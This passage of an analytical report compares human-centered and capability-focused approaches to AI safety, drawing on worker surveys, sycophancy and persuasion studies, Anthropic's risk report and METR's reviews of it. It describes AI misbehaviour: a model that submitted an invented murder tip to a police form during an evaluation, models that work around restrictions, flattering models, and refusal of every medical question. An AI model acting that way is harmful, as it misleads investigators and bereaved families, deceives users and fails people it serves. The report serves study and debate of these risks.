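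Workers leaned towards automation for 46.1% of the tasks, which had average ratings above 3, but felt strongly about few of them, with only 7% of tasks averaging 4 or more. The most common reason, given in 69% of favorable responses, was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, workers favored automating just 17.1% of tasks, and some said they would welcome help with tedious steps but not with the creative work.

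Shao and colleagues combined the two sets of ratings to sort tasks into four zones:

| Zone | Do workers want it automated? | Can agents do it? | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation "green light" | Yes | Yes | Deploy agents |
| Automation "red light" | No | Yes | Proceed with caution |
| R&D opportunity | Yes | Not yet | Direct research here |
| Low priority | No | Not yet | Leave for later |

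For tax preparers, one of the tasks was scheduling appointments with clients. If agents can do this, it belongs in the green-light zone if preparers want to hand it over, and in the red-light zone if they want to keep it because they value the contact with clients. Across the tasks, workers' wishes and agents' abilities were only weakly correlated, at 0.17.

The researchers also used a language model to match the tasks with start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator. They found that 41% of the matches fell in the red-light and low-priority zones, and called this a critical mismatch. That seems too strong, because the number of companies per task didn't differ significantly between zones. This suggests that founders and investors pay little attention to what workers want, but not that they prefer to automate tasks workers would rather keep.

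Workers and experts also rated how much human involvement each task needs, from none to constant. In 47 of the 104 occupations, the workers' most common choice was an equal partnership. For 47.5% of tasks, they chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. Shao and colleagues read this as a desire for control. But the question asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so some workers may instead have had a lower opinion of AI than the experts did.

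The experts' ratings date from early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. Many tasks have probably moved from the R&D zone to the green-light zone, and others from the low-priority zone to the red-light zone, where the conflict with workers is sharper. Workers' wishes may have changed too. The method should remain useful after the ratings are out of date, because it lets developers assess what people want separately from what a system can do.

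### Slow participation and reluctant companies

Ziems and colleagues concede that involving people takes time and that the companies that build the leading models have little reason to share control. They write that communities may need years to trust researchers, and that participation is "neither a panacea" nor easy to put into practice. A small set of companies, they add, now makes most decisions about how to align models.

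In reply, Ziems and colleagues point to projects that work differently. Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, involves speakers from data collection through training. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, has released open data and models. In the BigScience project, more than 1,000 researchers built BLOOM, a large multilingual model, and publicly documented their decisions. Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that such projects struggle with coordination, uneven resources and accountability. The examples show that people can build language models under shared control, but give leading companies no reason to do so.

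A better answer to the complaint about speed is that early involvement can save work when developers have misunderstood the problem. The interviews for the exercise coach took time, but the team learned from them what kind of coach to build before it had put effort into training a model to give advice. Early involvement will save less when developers understand the problem from the start, but they can't always know in advance whether they do.

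### If AI outperforms people

In *Open Questions in Human Centered LLMs*, the closing lecture of fall 2025, Yang listed the motions her students had debated. One was "Once AI outperforms humans, human-AI collaboration becomes irrelevant." If a person only makes the result worse, designing a system around partnership wastes effort.

Ziems and colleagues accept part of this. They don't want a person to approve every step, because that can add needless checking, and they say a model should sometimes do the whole job alone. But they think developers have moved too quickly towards full automation and overlooked what people and models can achieve together. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work from the group, Collaborative Gym, in which people and agents together did better on certain tasks than agents that could complete those tasks alone. That is a fair reply for the agents of 2024, but it gets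 weaker as agents improve, and on some tasks a human partner may already add nothing.

Other reasons for collaboration don't depend on the person being better at the task. People who hand over whole tasks may lose skills or never acquire them. Ziems and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which this effect depended on how people used AI, and those who questioned and corrected its work kept more of the chance to learn. A hospital might therefore want junior doctors to keep drafting some clinical notes themselves, even if a model writes better ones. It is for the hospital, its doctors and its patients to decide whether better notes are worth the loss of skill.

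## How this view of safety differs from one centered on capabilities

If junior doctors never learn to write clinical notes because a model writes them, the lost skill can count as a harm under a human-centered view of safety, even though the model works well and nobody has attacked it. The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies mostly deal with other dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that escapes its developers' control.

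Developers usually call a model safe if it refuses dangerous requests and avoids abusive output, even when someone tries to trick it. Ziems and colleagues want developers to look also for harms that build up over repeated use, since flattering replies that may be harmless individually could do harm over a year. They also want developers to ask whose definition of safety they are applying, because the best course depends on "who you ask" and on how developers measure harm and benefit. Finally, they want models to do good as well as avoid harm. A chatbot that refuses every medical question avoids giving dangerous advice, but it fails people who have nowhere else to ask.

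These aims can conflict with another of the survey's aims, letting people steer a model towards their own values and needs. Someone with an eating disorder might ask for a coach that treats extreme fasting as a reasonable goal, and a fully steerable model would comply. To prevent this, the developer has to set some of the model's behavior in advance and overrule the user, which again raises the question of who decides how the model should behave.

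The case for the human-centered view is strongest where a model's output looks fine on its own. Most chatbot users will never try to build a weapon, but many will ask about their health, marriage or job. Whether an answer helps or harms them can depend on personal facts that a test of the model alone doesn't include.

### Safety by capability thresholds

"Capability-focused safety" here means approaches that judge risk mainly by what a model can do and tie safeguards to that. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a clear example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), named loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption as risks of AI. He argued that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

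In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for particular abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August under that policy, covers thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. It also contains a long argument about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The argument starts from the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious damage unnoticed. The report also claims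 that known misalignment would cause little harm, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several other kinds.

Starting from capabilities is appealing because a missing ability rules out a harm in every setting. If a model can't help design a pathogen, it doesn't matter who is asking, what they want or how well the model understands them. Developers can also test for an ability before release, which matters when the harm would be irreversible, as in an engineered pandemic, because they can't learn by trial and error.

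This reasoning gets weaker as models improve. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, which evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards, and thought Anthropic's report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

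Thresholds also require good measurements. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less conviction, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

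The contrast between the two views is partly this report's reconstruction. Ziems and colleagues reject treating human-centered objectives as "simple patches or alignment problems downstream of capability scaling". They are objecting to the order in which developers do things, which doesn't commit them to a position on catastrophic risk. A company could follow the survey's advice at every stage and also refuse to release a model that crossed a capability threshold.

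Both camps also worry about misuse and favor red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior before someone else does. The survey examines whether models stay safe "under adversarial pressure", which any capability-focused developer would also ask. Amodei says the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ...", and much of Anthropic's misalignment argument concerns what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The two camps disagree mostly about which harms deserve attention first and what evidence would reveal them.

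### Harm from ordinary use

A model doesn't need any remarkable ability to tell people what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user in ways that sacrifice accuracy or the user's interests. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

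Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who got sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

The experiments compared sycophantic responses with less sycophantic ones, so they are good evidence that the flattery itself changed people's attitudes. But they measured what people intended to do, and an intention not to apologize may soon fade. The results support the human-centered view of where to look for harm, because a test for dangerous abilities would have missed this harm.

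The findings raise doubts about whether developers should simply ask users what they prefer, because participants preferred the model that made them less inclined to make peace. Training on such ratings, as developers do in RLHF, may produce more flattery.

Yang's group has also studied harms that could build up over a longer period. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, with Yang as last author, surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with simulated characters. They also analyzed 4,363 chat sessions, containing 413,509 messages, donated by 244 of the participants. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship, and people who used them that way reported lower well-being. The association with lower well-being was stronger among those who used the chatbots intensively, disclosed more about themselves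 or lacked strong support from other people.

The study surveyed people at only one time, so it can't establish that the chatbots caused the lower well-being. Unhappy people may seek out companion chatbots, and the most unhappy may use them most. Zhang and colleagues did account for people's social networks, which helps but doesn't solve this problem. If the chatbots did cause the lower well-being, this would be a clear case of one product having different effects on different users.

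A supporter of capability thresholds could accept both studies and still put catastrophic risk first. Flattery and loneliness harm people gradually, so developers can notice the harm after release and change the model, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen. That ordering is reasonable, but it depends on someone measuring the gradual harms. Developers can't rely on sales figures for this, because people tend to return to a chatbot that flatters them.

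### Disagreement over what is safe

Developers often ask people to label conversations as safe or unsafe, then train or test a model against the majority's answer. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) examines what that answer leaves out by analyzing 101,286 ratings of conversations between people and a chatbot. The raters varied in gender, age, ethnicity and education.

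The raters' backgrounds, often in combination, helped to predict their judgments. Ethnicity and gender had strong joint effects, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women, so comparing all women with all men would have missed part of the pattern. Raters of every ethnic group responded to how harmful a conversation was, especially Indigenous and South Asian raters. A developer who recruits a convenient pool of raters and averages their answers therefore chooses one group's idea of safety, probably without meaning to. The reward model that Ryan and colleagues examined similarly leaned towards American opinion.

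This kind of disagreement doesn't show that every definition is equally good, but developers still have to decide how a model should respond when one group finds a reply harmful and another finds it useful. They could adapt the model to each user, but that requires personal information and faces the problem with steerability.

People who disagree about whether a joke is offensive would presumably still agree that a chatbot shouldn't help anyone make nerve gas. Capability-focused safety gains a lot from concentrating on harms that nearly everyone wants to prevent, because a company can set one rule for all its users without first deciding what counts as an insult in each culture.

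Even so, people have to decide what probability of catastrophe counts as "low" risk, and who should bear that risk in return for which benefits. Communities that gain little from AI may accept less risk than its developers do. Technical experts can estimate the probability, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to choose the acceptable level for everyone. The survey's question about who decides therefore applies to capability thresholds as much as to how polite chatbots should be.

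### Social skill as a danger

Yang and colleagues argue that social awareness will make language technologies more "natural, helpful, and safe". A system that recognizes despair in an indirect remark can respond to it. But the ability to tell what someone fears or wants is also useful to a swindler, and Yang and colleagues warn in their position paper that people could use socially aware systems for manipulation.

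If social awareness is what makes AI persuasive, then a model with more information about its listener should be much better at changing their mind. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Their three experiments involved 76,977 people in the United Kingdom and 19 language models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and whether the models tailored arguments to the listener, to estimate the effect of each separately.

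Personalization made little difference, adding less than one percentage point to the change in people's opinions. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and the choice of instructions raised it by as much as 27%. Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than training. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

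This result is fairly reassuring about social awareness, at least for political arguments with strangers. It agrees with Moore and colleagues' experiment, in which o3 persuaded people although it was poor at finding out what its partner knew and wanted. In both cases, models could change minds without much understanding of the person they were talking to.

The result may not extend to every kind of influence. The experiments personalized short conversations about politics using some facts about each person. An AI companion may be able to draw on months of confidences from a user who doesn't want to disappoint it. Social awareness also covers norms, relationships and the course of an interaction, which a model can exploit without a profile of its user.

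The findings also complicate capability thresholds. Special training can matter more than size, so a developer who tests only the standard version of a model may underestimate how persuasive someone else could make it. AI companies have disagreed about whether these thresholds should cover persuasion. OpenAI stopped tracking it under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it to other policies, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September.

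It makes sense for developers to treat social skill as an ability that needs its own safeguards. Recognizing that a user is lonely may help a model suggest calling a friend or keep the user online for another hour, depending mostly on what the developer rewards.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site with a form for tips.

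The model wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

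The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, more than eleven weeks later. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the delay unacceptable and said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

Judged by capabilities, this was a minor event. Filling in a web form is an ordinary skill, and Haiku 4.5 was far weaker than Mythos 5, one of the two models at the center of the August risk report. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) put the incident in a group of cases with "minimal real-world impact" and rated them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents reported in July and September. That seems right as a ranking of the damage done.

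On this view, the incident still matters as a warning about stronger models. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviors it disclosed to "persistence", in which a model that can't finish a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. A more capable model that does this could do far more harm. But persistence explains the false tip rather poorly. The model had to carry out an example task, the page had a form, and the instructions allowed it to use forms. Nothing in the published account suggests it had to work around anything.

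A social explanation fits better, because the model wrote text suited to a tip form without acting on what the form is for. Of the seven social factors, it misjudged the *receiver*, a police force that may act on what it reads, and the *social norms* against inventing evidence. The *context* was a real murder investigation, although the model may have treated the page as an exercise. Haiku 4.5 could very likely have explained why false tips are wrong if someone had asked. If so, the failure would fit what Yang and colleagues suspected in 2024, that models have social knowledge they don't use.

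The test's designers also overlooked that detectives and bereaved families were indirect stakeholders. Anthropic couldn't have consulted them all in advance because the pages were chosen at random. But asking who might receive a submitted form would have given the designers a good reason to forbid submissions or use copies of the sites.

Anthropic responded by changing its training to make such behavior less likely and by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch similar cases. Cutting off access protects the police whether or not the model understands what a murder inquiry is, which is a strength of controlling what a model can reach. But this control isn't enough for a product that people use to book appointments, apply for jobs and write to public offices, because the model has to submit forms and distinguish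 those it should submit from those it must leave alone.
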